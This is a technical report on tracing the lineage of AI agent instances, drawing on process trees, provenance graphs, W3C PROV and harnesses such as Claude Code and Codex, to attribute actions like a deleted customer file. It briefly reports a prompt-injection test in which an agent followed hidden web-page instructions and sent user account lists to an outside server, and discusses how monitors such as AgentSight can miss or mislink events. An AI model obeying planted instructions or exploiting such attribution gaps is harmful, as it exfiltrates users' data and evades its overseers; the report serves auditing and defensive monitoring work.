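# Recording the lineage of AI agent instances: lessons from operating-system provenance graphs and process-tree forensics

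## Processes, provenance graphs and AI agent instances

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model requests, such as running a command or editing a file. Agents can start other agents. An agent instance is one continuing run of a model with its own context, instructions and tools. Its lineage is the chain of creators behind it, from the instance that started it back to a person or a scheduled job. Investigators usually want the lineage after something has gone wrong, and by then most of the instances have finished.

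Operating systems have had a similar problem with ordinary programs for decades. A computer may run thousands of programs in an hour, many for less than a second, and an analyst who finds a damaged file has to work out which one damaged it and what started that program. The two main tools for this are the process tree and the provenance graph, and both apply in part to agents.

### Processes and process trees

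A process is a running program with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, creates processes, divides the processor's time among them and gives each a number, the process identifier (PID). A process must go through the kernel to reach the disk or the network, using a fixed set of requests called system calls. One system call opens a file, another reads from it, and another creates a new process. Most of a program's effects outside its own memory go through system calls, so monitoring them is a good way to observe what the program does.

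The classic way to create a process on Linux is the system call fork, which duplicates the process that calls it, according to the Linux manual pages' *fork(2)*. The caller is the parent and the duplicate is the child. They have separate memory, with the same content at the moment of the split, and the child inherits copies of the parent's open files. The child gets its own PID, and the kernel keeps the parent's PID with it. The child then usually calls execve, which replaces its program with a different one. This is how a shell, the program that reads typed commands, turns a copy of itself into a sorting tool or a text editor.

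Soon after a process exits, the kernel discards its entry, and no live table on the machine then shows that the process existed or which process was its parent. The only remaining record is whatever another program wrote to a log, which is a stored list of events in time order.

Endpoint detection tools keep such a log for security teams (an endpoint is a laptop or server). A sensor on the machine receives a notice each time a process starts or exits. For each start, it stores the time, the PID, the parent's PID, the program, the command line and the user account, and it commonly sends these to a central server. The server rebuilds the tree by matching the parent PID in each event to the PID in an earlier one. Suppose the log shows a mail program with PID 900, a word processor with PID 912 and parent 900, a shell with PID 930 and parent 912, and a download tool with PID 931 and parent 930.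 Even if all four exited by noon, an analyst can join the four rows that evening and recover the chain, which looks very much like the result of opening a malicious email attachment.

A process tree records only which process created which. If the download tool saves a script and the system's scheduler runs it at midnight, the new process has the scheduler as its parent. The tree doesn't link the new process to the download tool, even though the process runs a file that the tool saved.

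### Provenance graphs and PASS

A provenance graph puts the files in. Its nodes are processes, files and other entities, and its edges record which one created, read or wrote which. Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues (2006), in *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems*, described an early system that built such a graph automatically. The Provenance-Aware Storage System, or PASS, was a modified Linux kernel with its own file system, written at Harvard. (Later systems such as CamFlow also gather provenance inside the kernel.) Their running example is the command `sort a > b`, which sorts the lines of file a and puts the result in file b:

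1. The shell forks. The child opens b for output and calls execve to become the sort program.
2. At execve, PASS attaches a set of records to the process: the command line, the environment settings, the program's name, the PID, the kernel version, the loaded kernel modules and a reference to the program file.
3. When the process reads a, PASS adds a record to the process with a as an input.
4. When the process writes b, PASS adds a record to b with the process as an input.
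5. PASS saves the provenance of b in a database, under a unique reference that it calls a pnode number.

Repeated reads of the same file add nothing, because PASS drops exact duplicates.

A query finds the ancestry of b by following these references backwards from b to the sort process, then to a, then to the process that wrote a, and so on until the references run out. After a build of the Linux kernel, the main database held 472,356 records and the longest line of ancestors was 15 steps. Reconstructing the commands that had produced a file took 65 milliseconds on average on a 500 MHz machine, with nearly 500 lookups per file. The same group (Holland, Braun and colleagues) later argued that common database models handle this kind of traversal poorly and proposed a query language for graphs.

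Collection slowed the kernel build by 10.5 percent. A test that created 2,500 small files fared much worse, going from 0.91 to 3.02 seconds.

PASS served people who wanted to know how a file was produced. One early user, a computational biologist, used it to regenerate the exact commands behind her protein comparisons. Its records reflect that purpose and lack information that someone investigating a deletion would need. The basic records for a process include its PID but not its parent's PID, and no basic record type covers file deletion. PASS keeps a process's history on disk only as part of the provenance of files the process wrote, so a process that wrote nothing to a PASS volume leaves no entry.

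PASS could also record too much. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues were baffled to find the program that mounts disks among the ancestors of a simple sorted file. It appeared there because a standard library reads the table of mounted disks, which the mounting program had written. Though real, the link was almost always useless. PASS does not follow data inside a process, so it has to treat everything a process has read as a possible influence on everything the process writes afterwards. For programs that run for days, this leads to "dependency explosion", in which every output seems to depend on every earlier input.

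### Why nodes need versions

Files change, and a graph with one node per file soon contradicts itself. In an example from the PASS work, two processes run at the same time:

| Order | Process P | Process Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads a | |
| 2 | | reads b |
| 3 | writes b | |
| 4 | | writes a |

Process P read the old contents of file a and wrote new contents to file b, while process Q read the old contents of b and wrote new contents to a. If each file has only one node, the graph contains a cycle in which Q is an ancestor of a, a of P, P of b, and b of Q. Each would then be its own ancestor, which is impossible. Using separate nodes for each file's old and new contents removes the cycle.

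The hard part is deciding when a new version begins. Starting one at every write avoids cycles but creates too many database records. PASS instead grouped writes, normally ending a version when the last program using the file closed it, but grouping allows cycles. PASS therefore checked the graph before adding each record. If the record would create a cycle, PASS started a new version of every process in the cycle and merged those versions into one node, whose provenance was the union of theirs. The paper calls the cycle-breaking code the greatest source of errors in the system. Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues wrote in *Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection*, from the same project, that they still had no satisfactory algorithm.

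A scientist who wants to repeat a computation can tolerate merging, but it removes information needed for attribution, because the merged node no longer separates what P wrote from what Q wrote. Two agent instances that pass notes back and forth through shared files could produce the same pattern.

### Watching and being told

Braun and colleagues distinguished observed provenance from disclosed provenance, and the difference matters a good deal for agents. In observed provenance, the system derives the history by watching what programs do. This needs no cooperation from the programs, but the history may not capture what the events mean. In disclosed provenance, a user or an application reports the history. These reports carry more meaning, but they exist only where someone has written software to produce them.

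*Layering in Provenance Systems*, a later paper from the group by Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues, gives the example of a web browser that downloads a virus. Only the browser has the address the virus came from, and only PASS has the list of files the virus went on to affect. An investigator needs both, so the browser needs some way to pass the address down to PASS. With an AI agent, the harness (the ordinary software that calls the model and runs its tool requests) is in the browser's position. It can identify which instance asked for a command, while the kernel has the record of what the command did.

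### The W3C vocabulary and its "agent"

Records from different layers combine more easily if they share terms. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for provenance. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types:

- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An **activity** occurs over a period of time and acts on entities: editing a file, for instance, or running a query.
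- An **agent** bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) treats every revision of a document as a new entity, so things that change get versions, as in PASS. The arrows in its diagrams point back in time, which is also the direction in which an investigator traces events.

The word "agent" has a broader meaning in PROV than in AI. In PROV, an agent can be a person, a company, a piece of software or an inanimate object. A "software agent" is any running software, such as the sort program, and need not involve a language model. Using "PROV agent" for this broad sense and plain "agent" for AI agents is the safest way to avoid confusion.

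Three of PROV's relations will be useful for agent lineage. *Start* links an activity to the entity that triggered it and, optionally, to the earlier activity that produced the trigger. *Invalidation* marks the destruction or expiry of an entity, such as the deletion of a file, and can include the activity responsible. *Delegation* means that one PROV agent acts on behalf of another, and the agent that delegated keeps some responsibility for the outcome. Starting something is different from delegating to it, and a log of process starts is evidence only of starting. PROV defines a format for these records, but another system has to collect the data.

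### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness runs on the user's machine. It assembles a request containing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far, and sends it over the network to a server that runs the model. The text the model receives is its context. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this shell command in this directory". If the model produces a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole request again. One user request can lead to hundreds of rounds.

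Codex sends the whole list of messages and tool results with each request, so the server does not have to remember earlier requests. The harness maintains this list from one call to the next. When the list grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a shorter one that represents the conversation, a step called compaction. The latest request may therefore no longer contain the text that led to an earlier action.

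Process logs may show only some of this loop's tool calls. Codex's shell tool starts local processes, which an endpoint sensor can log. Calls to web search, which the model provider's service supplies, or to a planning tool built into the harness need not start any. An instance can also outlast the process that hosts it. *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (2026) describes how Codex keeps conversations in a database, where they survive a restart and can be resumed or forked.

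A subagent is an instance that another instance, its parent, has started through the harness. The parent can spawn it, which starts it with a fresh context and a task description, or fork it, which starts it with the parent's context up to that point. The term "fork" comes from the system call, which also gives the child a copy of what the parent had. But every process fork goes through the kernel, which assigns a PID and records the parent. A harness can fork an agent just by copying a list in its own memory, and the parent link exists only if the harness's programmers chose to store it.

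### Four instances and a deleted file

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a harness as process 4120 on one of its servers, and the harness runs a root instance, A0.

| Event | Trace in the operating system |
|---|---|
| Process 4120 starts and runs A0 | One new process, 4120 |
| A0 spawns A1 inside process 4120 | No new process |
| A0 forks A2, also inside process 4120 | No new process |
| A2 runs a shell command, which queues a job and exits after 40 milliseconds | A short-lived child of 4120 |
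| The job starts A3 in a container on another machine | A new process there, with a local parent |
| A3 deletes a customer file | A deletion by a process in the container |

A container is an isolated environment for running programs on a shared machine. The customer complains the next day, by which time all four instances have finished. What record would show who caused the deletion?

The process tree on the second machine traces the deletion only as far as the software that launched the container. The tree on the first machine contains the shell command, if the sensor recorded it, and shows process 4120 as its parent, but three instances ran in that process and any of them could have issued the command. Running PASS on both machines would do no better, because it does not record who deletes a file and its prototype did not track data across the network, which the job presumably crossed.

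PROV could at least express the answer, treating the shell command and A3's run as activities and the job as the trigger:

```
wasGeneratedBy(job, shell_command, t1)
wasStartedBy(A3_run, job, shell_command, t2)
wasInvalidatedBy(customer_file, A3_run, t3)
```

Somebody still has to collect the evidence for each line, and none of them includes the fact that the shell command came from A2 or that A2 came from A0. In this setup, only the harness could have logged either fact.

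"Caused" is also ambiguous. A3 performed the deletion, and A2 queued the job that started A3. A0 supplied the context that A2 inherited, which may have contained the instruction that led to the deletion, and a person or a schedule started process 4120. A1 probably had nothing to do with it, but an investigator can't rule A1 out using a record with no detail below the level of process 4120.

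## Deciding what counts as one agent instance

To clear A1, an investigator needs a unit smaller than process 4120, and the operating system doesn't supply one. The kernel decides what counts as a process, but the people who write the harness decide what counts as an agent instance, and their definitions vary. Defining an instance as one continuing run of a model is workable, but it doesn't settle whether a run is still the same run after a restart, a summary of its history or a change of model, all of which are common.

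### Why a process tree is not an agent tree

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a good test case because its documentation describes sessions and subagents in detail. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has its own context, and up to 20 can run at once by default. *Subagents*, an unofficial guide, says they all run in the parent's process, where a JavaScript facility called AsyncLocalStorage keeps their data separate. The guide may be out of date, since it describes unlimited nesting and Anthropic gives a default limit of three layers. But its account of a shared process is consistent with Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, which says background subagents can end along with the process of the session that started them.

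Claude Code also has teams, in which a lead session starts teammates that message one another. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, all teammates run inside the lead's terminal by default, but a user can give each one its own terminal pane, and so its own process. This display setting therefore changes the process tree but not the agent tree.

A single process can also host several conversations in turn. The command `/branch` copies the current conversation and switches the running process to the copy, leaving the process tree unchanged. Background subagents keep working, but their output now goes to the copy instead of the conversation that started them.

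One agent instance can also start many processes. An instance that compiles a program, runs its tests and commits the result starts at least one process for each step, and most exit within seconds. A subagent can leave a shell command running after its turn ends.

An instance can also move between processes. When a user resumes a saved session, Claude Code loads the conversation from its transcript file into a new process, usually with the same model. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* explains how to copy that file to another machine and resume there. The kernel has no record linking the two processes. In between, the instance may have no process. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes background sessions that stay in a list after their processes exit and restart where they left off when the user replies. By default, Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days.

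Session identifiers don't fully settle what counts as one agent instance. Anthropic warns that if someone resumes the same session in two terminals without forking it, messages from both terminals end up interleaved in one transcript.

The model itself usually runs on a remote server, as it does for Codex. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a single conversation can move between many chips in different parts of the world. A process tree from the provider's data center would show inference servers rather than agents.

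### Testing the candidate boundaries

We could plausibly define an instance by its process, session, context, task or credential (the key or account it acts under). "Context" has two rows in the table below because it can mean either the exact text the model receives or the history the harness carries from one call to the next. "Restart" here means the host process stops and a new one picks up the same work. "Resumption" means someone reopens a finished instance, perhaps with new instructions.

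| Boundary | Restart | Resumption | Compaction | Change of model | Instances it lumps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Breaks | Breaks if the process is new | Holds | Holds | All subagents inside one harness process |
| Session | Holds if saved | Holds | Holds | Holds | A main conversation and its subagents |
| Context as exact text | Breaks at the next call | Breaks | Breaks | Holds until the next call | A new fork and its parent |
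| Context as a continuing history | Holds if saved | Holds | Holds | Holds | None, if each fork gets its own identifier |
| Task | Holds | Breaks if the instructions change | Holds | Holds | Instances working on a shared task |
| Credential | Usually holds | May break on another machine | Holds | May break with a new provider | Everything one account runs |

Defining an instance by its continuing history works best. Under this rule, an instance begins when a harness creates a new line of context, either fresh or copied, and lasts as long as the harness builds each new context from the saved state of the one before. Each period of activity within one process is a segment of the instance, which can have many segments. Anthropic's usage is close to this. Every new invocation of a subagent creates a new instance, while resuming one "starts a new run of the agent under the same ID".

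Compaction is the least obvious case because the run continues from a summarized history, but treating the continued run as a new instance would be awkward. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), the orchestrator, which hands out the work, undergoes compaction while its subagents are still running. The harness then gives it a list of those subagents, the background computations and the open tasks, and it carries on. If compaction ended the instance, every running subagent would lose its parent partway through its work. The problem is likely to be widespread, because *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) finds the same core loop in Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents.

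A change of model raises a similar objection, since a different model may behave differently. But the model can change in the middle of a task for trivial reasons. If a subagent's model becomes unavailable, Claude Code can switch the subagent to a fallback model, and the subagent keeps working. Counting the switch as the start of a new instance would give one task two instances, and the only cause of the second would be a server failure. It is better to record the model with every call and log each compaction as an event. Claude Code already logs compactions, including the number of tokens (word fragments) in use beforehand. An investigator can later split an instance at a model change or compaction, but can join separate instances only if the log contains a link between them.

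*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) goes further and treats the model, the harness and the machine as replaceable. It defines a persistent agent as an identity, a durable memory and a versioned body of code and prompts. In a supervised study, an agent was moved from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. After a separate qualification run, all five round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five controls that stayed on one system. This definition is useful for asking whether a long-lived assistant is still the same assistant, but it's too coarse for tracing a deletion, because each move is expected to start a fresh harness session and one persistent agent can therefore contain many instances.

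Their work also shows a weakness in any stable identifier. If somebody copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies have the same identifier and both can act. In a lineage record, moving a saved session can continue the same instance, but a copy that runs alongside the original is a fork and needs its own identifier.

None of this settles how many agents there are in a legal or moral sense. Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent that starts seventeen copies of itself, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. They separate "thin" identity, which ties an action to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. A lineage record can list eighteen instances, one for each line of context, without settling whether they are one agent in the thick sense. It is mainly useful for thin identity, because investigators can use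 it to trace an action back to a person.

### A procedure for fixing the unit

Whoever runs a harness can fix the unit in five steps:

1. List everything that can happen to an instance: start, spawn, fork, restart, resumption, compaction, change of model, copying and deletion.
2. Write down, for each event, whether the same instance continues or a new one begins. Under the continuing-history rule, only a start, a spawn, a fork or a copy that runs separately begins a new one.
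3. Issue a new identifier at those events and at no others.
4. Log the remaining events under the existing identifier, along with the process, machine and model in use.
5. Take one record from each side of every event and check that the software treats the pair as the rule requires.

The last step matters because software can apply a different rule from the one in its documentation. Case (2026), in *Operational Identity*, gives a formal way to find such mismatches. A system's declared rule sorts its records into groups that refer to the same thing. Its working parts also sort the records, for example by assigning identifiers or by refusing to look something up. Write *r* ~ *s* when the declared rule puts records *r* and *s* together, and T(*r*) for how the software treats *r*. A pair is a "divergence witness" if

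*r* ~ *s* and T(*r*) ≠ T(*s*).

Suppose an instance leaves record *r*₀ before a restart, *r*₁ after it and *r*₂ after a later compaction. The declared rule gives one group, {*r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂}. A dashboard that identifies instances by PID gives two groups, {*r*₀} and {*r*₁, *r*₂}, so the pair (*r*₀, *r*₁) is a witness to the disagreement. Every record is accurate and the dashboard is consistent, so an ordinary consistency check would miss the problem.

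Claude Code had a similar mismatch. Claude can give a subagent a name as well as an ID, and before version 2.1.299 only the ID still worked after a restart. In the current version, a name assigned in the main conversation also works after a restart, but only if Claude assigned it after that conversation's last compaction. So whether the harness can find a subagent by name may depend on when its parent conversation was last compacted.

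Case's example of a fork shows why step 2 has to be explicit. A weather or traffic monitoring station splits into two records, with different sensors at the same site. Both records still refer to the original station if the rule is based on the site, but neither does if it is based on the sensor. Both rules are coherent, and the fork alone doesn't determine which one to use.

Case's audit returns pass, fail or, when the auditor can't see enough of the system, indeterminate. A pass can become a fail even if the software hasn't changed. For example, a log might give X and Y different identifiers and show no link between them. If a recovered entry later shows that Y was X after a resumption, the declared rule now counts them as one instance, and the same log fails.

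However, the audit checks only for records that the software wrongly separates, which is a serious gap for this use. A field containing PID 4120 would pass even though it lumps A0, A1 and A2 together. Case allows this because another field might tell them apart, which is reasonable for a single field but not for a whole lineage record. Investigators also need to check that, for any two records from different instances, the stored fields taken together show that the instances differ.

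### AgentSight: joining the two trees from outside

Even with a clear definition of an agent instance, someone still has to match operating-system events to instances. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *AgentSight* without changing the harness. Their tool collects two streams of events using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, verified monitoring programs inside the kernel.

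One stream is the agent's conversation with the model. The traffic is encrypted, so AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library's read and write functions and copies the unencrypted text. The other stream comes from the kernel and includes new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel tracks process creation and keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

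AgentSight then links model responses to system events using three signals:

- **Process lineage:** the event came from the agent's process or a descendant.
- **Time:** the event followed a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

For example, if a response contains the command `gcc main.c` and a descendant of the agent runs gcc on that file 200 milliseconds later, the process lineage, timing and arguments all match. A second language model checks the combined trace for suspicious behavior and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

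The team tested AgentSight on three cases. In the first, an agent had to download and build a C project whose README led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and merged 521 events into 37, from which the second model flagged an attack with high confidence. In the second case, AgentSight detected an agent repeating the same failed web search. In the third, six Claude Code subagents worked on one code repository, and 3,153 events remained after merging. The trace showed that frontend and testing agents were held up by each other's work and by locked files.

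These results are a good reason to look at both streams together, but they provide little evidence about whether each link was right. Cutting a trace from 521 events to 37 makes it much easier to read but doesn't measure accuracy, and the paper gives no rate of wrong or missed matches for any case.

Zheng and colleagues measured the cost with Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without:

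| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead is 2.9 percent, which supports the paper's claim of less than 3 percent, though two of the three tasks exceeded 3 percent. With three runs and no reported spread, the 0.32-second difference in compilation could easily be noise. The overhead looks modest, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

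The paper describes the network and kernel boundaries as stable and unavoidable, but tracing real agents has proved more complicated. The documentation for a later release, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, explains that Claude Code and Node.js programs include their own encryption libraries, so the tool has to find the right functions inside each program. It cannot trace the Cursor code editor through eBPF, so it reads Cursor's session files instead. It also uses session files, plus snapshots of running processes, when it lacks the privileges for eBPF. Session files can identify instances in a way that kernel events can't, but the agent software writes them, so part of the record has gone from observed to disclosed, in the terms Braun and colleagues used.

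### What timing cannot settle

Suppose A1 and A2 receive responses 80 milliseconds apart, each asking for `./cleanup.sh`. Two cleanup processes start within the next 200 milliseconds. The first deletes a file and the second finds nothing left to delete. Both descend from process 4120, fall within the time window after each response, and have identical arguments, so AgentSight's three signals are not enough to determine which instance deleted the file. Forks may make this ambiguity more common, since two instances with the same history will often ask for the same thing.

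A rough calculation shows how quickly the windows overlap. Let *n* instances share a process, each receiving responses at random times at an average rate of λ per second, and let the window be *w* seconds. The chance that at least one other instance also received a response in the window before a given event is

1 − e^(−(*n*−1)λ*w*).

These estimates assume that each instance responds at random times, about once every five seconds. With six instances and a 500-millisecond window, time alone would leave more than one candidate about 39 percent of the time. With 20 instances, the figure is 85 percent. Cutting the window to 100 milliseconds lowers these to about 10 and 32 percent. They are not error rates, because real traffic isn't random in this way and different arguments will resolve many of the overlaps.

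A shorter window also misses more commands. A command that needs a person's approval may start minutes after the response that requested it. Then only lineage and arguments are left to match the two, and lineage can't separate instances in the same process.

The harness can avoid the guesswork because it already tracks which instance made each tool call. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes an `agent_id` on each subagent message in the TypeScript version, which stays the same when the subagent resumes. When a program forks a process, the kernel returns the child's PID to the caller. A harness that logged this PID next to the instance's identifier would link every process it starts directly to an instance. The process tree could then link their descendants to the same instance, as long as the chain of parents stays intact.

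The table below shows the mapping for the deleted customer file. The last row, which is not part of the original case, shows the effect of a resumption.

| Instance | Process that hosted it | Tool processes it started | What process logs alone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 4120 | None | Process 4120 ran |
| A1 | 4120, shared with A0 and A2 | None | No sign that A1 existed |
| A2 | 4120, shared with A0 and A1 | One shell command, for 40 milliseconds | A command came from 4120, and any of the three could have requested it |
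| A3 | A process in a container on another machine | None | That process deleted the file, and its parent was local |
| A0, if someone resumes it the next day | A new process with its own PID | None yet | An apparently unrelated process ran |

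## Recording how an instance came from its parent

A1 and A2 had the same creator and ran in the same process, but they started with different information. A1 received a task description and some standard project files, while A2 received everything A0 had read up to that point. If A0 had read an instruction to delete customer files, A2 would have started with a copy of it. A record that lists only each instance's creator would not show this difference.

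Linux makes similar distinctions between processes and defines them exactly, so its system calls are a useful first model for agents.

### What Linux copies, shares and replaces

At a fork, the kernel uses copy-on-write to delay copying the parent's memory contents. It copies the page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory, and marks the writable pages read-only for both processes. When either process tries to write to one of these pages, the kernel first gives it a private copy. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics* that duplicating the memory structures still accounts for 78.89 percent of a fork's duration.

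The child also inherits the parent's file descriptors, the numbers a process uses to refer to its open files, pipes and network connections. The child gets its own table of descriptors, but each entry points to the same open file as the parent's, so the two processes share a position in that file. If the child reads 100 bytes, the parent's next read starts 100 bytes further on.

The execve call replaces a process's program and memory without creating a new process, so the PID and parent stay the same. File descriptors stay open unless the program has marked them "close-on-exec". When a shell forks to start a program, the kernel sets up a copy of the shell's memory, then discards it moments later when the child calls execve. The vfork call avoids this by letting the child use the parent's memory and suspending the parent until the child calls execve or exits.

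With clone, the caller chooses what to share. Sharing nearly everything produces a thread, a separate line of execution inside the same process.

| Operation | New process? | Memory | Open files | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | Yes | Same contents, copied on write | Own descriptors for the same open files | Same |
| vfork | Yes | Borrowed while the parent waits | Own descriptors for the same open files | Same until execve |
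| execve | No | Replaced | Kept, unless marked close-on-exec | Replaced |
| clone, for a thread | No | Shared | Shared | Same |

### Forked and spawned agents

According to Anthropic, a fork in Claude Code starts with the parent's whole conversation, system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context), tools and model. Only the fork's final result goes back to the parent. Since version 2.1.302, Claude can start forks on its own by default.

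Codex does something similar when it forks. It takes a snapshot of the parent's history, creates a new conversation from it and then sends the child its task. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe these steps in *Capture the lifecycle* because they needed this detail for KVTether, a system that manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results of a model's work on a context. Two contexts with the same opening text can share those results, much as two processes share memory pages until one of them writes. KVTether keeps the shared part for as long as either context needs it.

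The child's context differs slightly from the parent's. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* shows two forks with an identical opening, followed by placeholder tool results and a different task for each. A record therefore has to separate what the child inherited from what the harness added.

An agent's inherited context is text, so it is easier to record in full than the memory of a process, which nobody routinely logs when the process forks. In the three workloads that Fu and colleagues traced, a request accumulated between 9,000 and 374,000 tokens of input, which is small enough to store.

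A spawn is more like a fork followed by execve, because the child gets a task from its parent but none of its parent's working memory. In Claude Code, the fresh context still contains quite a lot:

- the subagent's own system prompt;
- a task message that the parent wrote;
- the project's instruction files, named CLAUDE.md;
- a snapshot of the code repository's status;
- any skills (reusable written procedures) that the subagent's definition preloads.

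Soldani (2026) warns in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that a fresh subagent isn't necessarily independent of its parent. It acts under the same credentials, usually reads the same project instructions, and by default runs on the same model.

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, give a formal model of inheritance. Write *m*(*a*) for the memory of parent *a* and *m*(*b*) for the memory of child *b*. There are three modes:

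- **inherit-full:** *m*(*b*) ⊆ *m*(*a*)
- **inherit-partial:** *m*(*b*) ⊆ σ(*a*, *b*), where σ(*a*, *b*) is the part of *m*(*a*) that the parent selects
- **agent-agnostic:** *m*(*b*) = ∅

The first two modes are upper limits on what a child may access. A child that received nothing would satisfy both, so the mode alone doesn't show what the child received. The model also counts persistent workspace files as memory. By that definition, a Claude Code subagent that loads CLAUDE.md partly inherits its memory, even though Anthropic describes the subagent's context as fresh.

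### Names and settings that mislead

Harnesses use the word "fork" inconsistently. A Claude Code skill with the setting `context: fork` runs in a subagent that has no conversation history. When a call to start a subagent omits the type, Qwen's harness creates a fork, but Claude Code starts a fresh general-purpose subagent if one is available. The harness should therefore record the kind of derivation based on what the child received, regardless of the tool's name.

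A subagent's configuration file also may not show the settings it ran with. Anthropic lists four places that can set a subagent's model, in order of priority, and an organization's list of permitted models can override the result. If the main conversation is in a mode that approves file edits automatically, the subagent runs in that mode too, regardless of its own permission setting. The same definition can give a subagent fewer tools in the background than in the foreground. Claude Code picks up most edits to a definition file within seconds, so two subagents called `code-reviewer` that started an hour apart may have had different instructions. It also ignores misspelled fields without an error, so an intended restriction may never have applied.

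A harness should log the model, tools and permissions the child actually got. A copy of the definition file is also useful, but it can't replace that log.

### Quine: every agent as a process

*Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a program of about 5,700 lines that runs each agent as an ordinary Unix process. The PID is the agent's identity, the command-line arguments contain its task, and its exit status reports success or failure. The model has four tools: `sh`, `fork`, `exec` and `exit`.

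In one trial, an agent had eight turns to search 1,000 files for any that contained something other than random text. It started 10 workers, and some of those started more, for a total of 36 sessions in three levels. A process log would show this run's agent tree directly, but it could not do so for instances that share process 4120.

But the log would not show what each child inherited. The tool is named `fork`, but Ke says each child begins with an independent context window, so in this report's terms the operation is a spawn. Elsewhere Ke writes that children inherit "context history", so the description isn't fully consistent. An agent can also start another by running `./quine` through its shell tool. The new agent's parent process may then be a shell, and the agent that created it would be its grandparent.

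Quine's `exec` lets an agent continue past the limit of its context. The agent saves notes in environment variables (short named values attached to a process) or in files, then replaces itself with a fresh copy of Quine that has the same task. The process keeps its PID, parent and open files but loses the conversation. One agent did this 9 times on a retrieval task with 178,000 tokens of input, and a run with 279,000 tokens needed about 12 replacements. Loading the whole input at once failed on 5 of 8 samples, while the version with `exec` succeeded on all 8. Ke presents these results as demonstrations of feasibility, and eight samples are too few to show much more.

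An endpoint log of the longest run would contain one PID and about a dozen execve events with the same program and arguments. The useful differences would be in the notes, which command-line logging misses. PASS saved the environment settings at every execve, so it would have captured the notes kept in environment variables.

### Compaction and restart

Compaction resembles `exec` because the instance continues with most of its history gone. Fu and colleagues break it into smaller operations:

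1. The harness forks a temporary context from the main one, up to a chosen message.
2. It marks the temporary context for a single use.
3. It adds an instruction to summarize.
4. The model writes the summary.
5. The harness replaces the chosen range of messages in the main context with that summary.

During compaction, a short-lived child instance writes a summary that replaces part of its parent's history. The parent keeps its identifier under the boundary rule set earlier, but any later fork inherits the summary instead of the original messages. If A0 compacted its context before forking A2, an instruction to "delete test accounts after checking with the owner" might have reached A2 as "delete test accounts". The compaction event should therefore include the range of messages replaced, the summary, and a fingerprint of the context before and after.

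Restarts are simpler. Claude Code runs user-supplied scripts, called hooks, at set events. Soldani lists five start types that it reports to them: `startup`, `resume`, `clear`, `compact` and `fork`. Under the continuing-history rule, `resume` and `compact` continue an instance, and the other three begin a new one. `clear` begins a new instance even if the process stays the same, because it discards the conversation. Subagents have a separate event, `SubagentStart`.

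### Workers that share state

Subagents in one process resemble threads only partly, because each has its own context. Threads share memory, so one can immediately read a value that another has changed, and normally nothing logs the exchange. If an agent changes a shared file, the change usually doesn't affect another agent until that agent reads the file with a tool call, and the harness can log both the write and the read.

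Some state does behave like shared memory. If the user grants a background subagent's permission request for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies the grant to the whole session, including the main conversation. A1's request could therefore change what A0 is allowed to do without adding anything to A0's context. Subagents can also share the parent session's connection to an external tool server, which is close to inheriting a file descriptor. Their requests may then be indistinguishable in the server's own log.

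For shared state, the harness has to log the starting permissions and each later change, including which instance prompted the change and which instances it affected.

### Branches that end in a commit or an abort

Some agents try several solutions in parallel and keep one. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes an operating-system feature for this called the branch context, which combines a private view of the files with a group of processes. Several branches start from one parent state, which stays frozen while they run, and each branch's changes go into a separate layer. When the first branch commits, its changes are applied to the parent and the other branches become invalid. A branch can also abort, which discards its layer, and branches can contain other branches.

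Wang and Zheng built the file part, BranchFS. Creating a branch took 292 microseconds with 100 files and 310 with 10,000, so workspace size made almost no difference. The process part, a system call named `branch()`, is only a design so far.

The design raises three problems for lineage. First, under `branch()`, a winning process could take over its parent's PID so that the caller sees one continuous process. That PID would then identify the parent before the commit and the child afterwards. Second, an abort deletes the branch's file changes, including any lineage log stored in the workspace. Third, an abort can't undo effects outside the file system. A losing branch may already have deleted a customer's file over the network, and its record would be the only local explanation for the deletion. The lineage record must therefore be stored outside the branch, and failed branches need entries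 as complete as the winner's.

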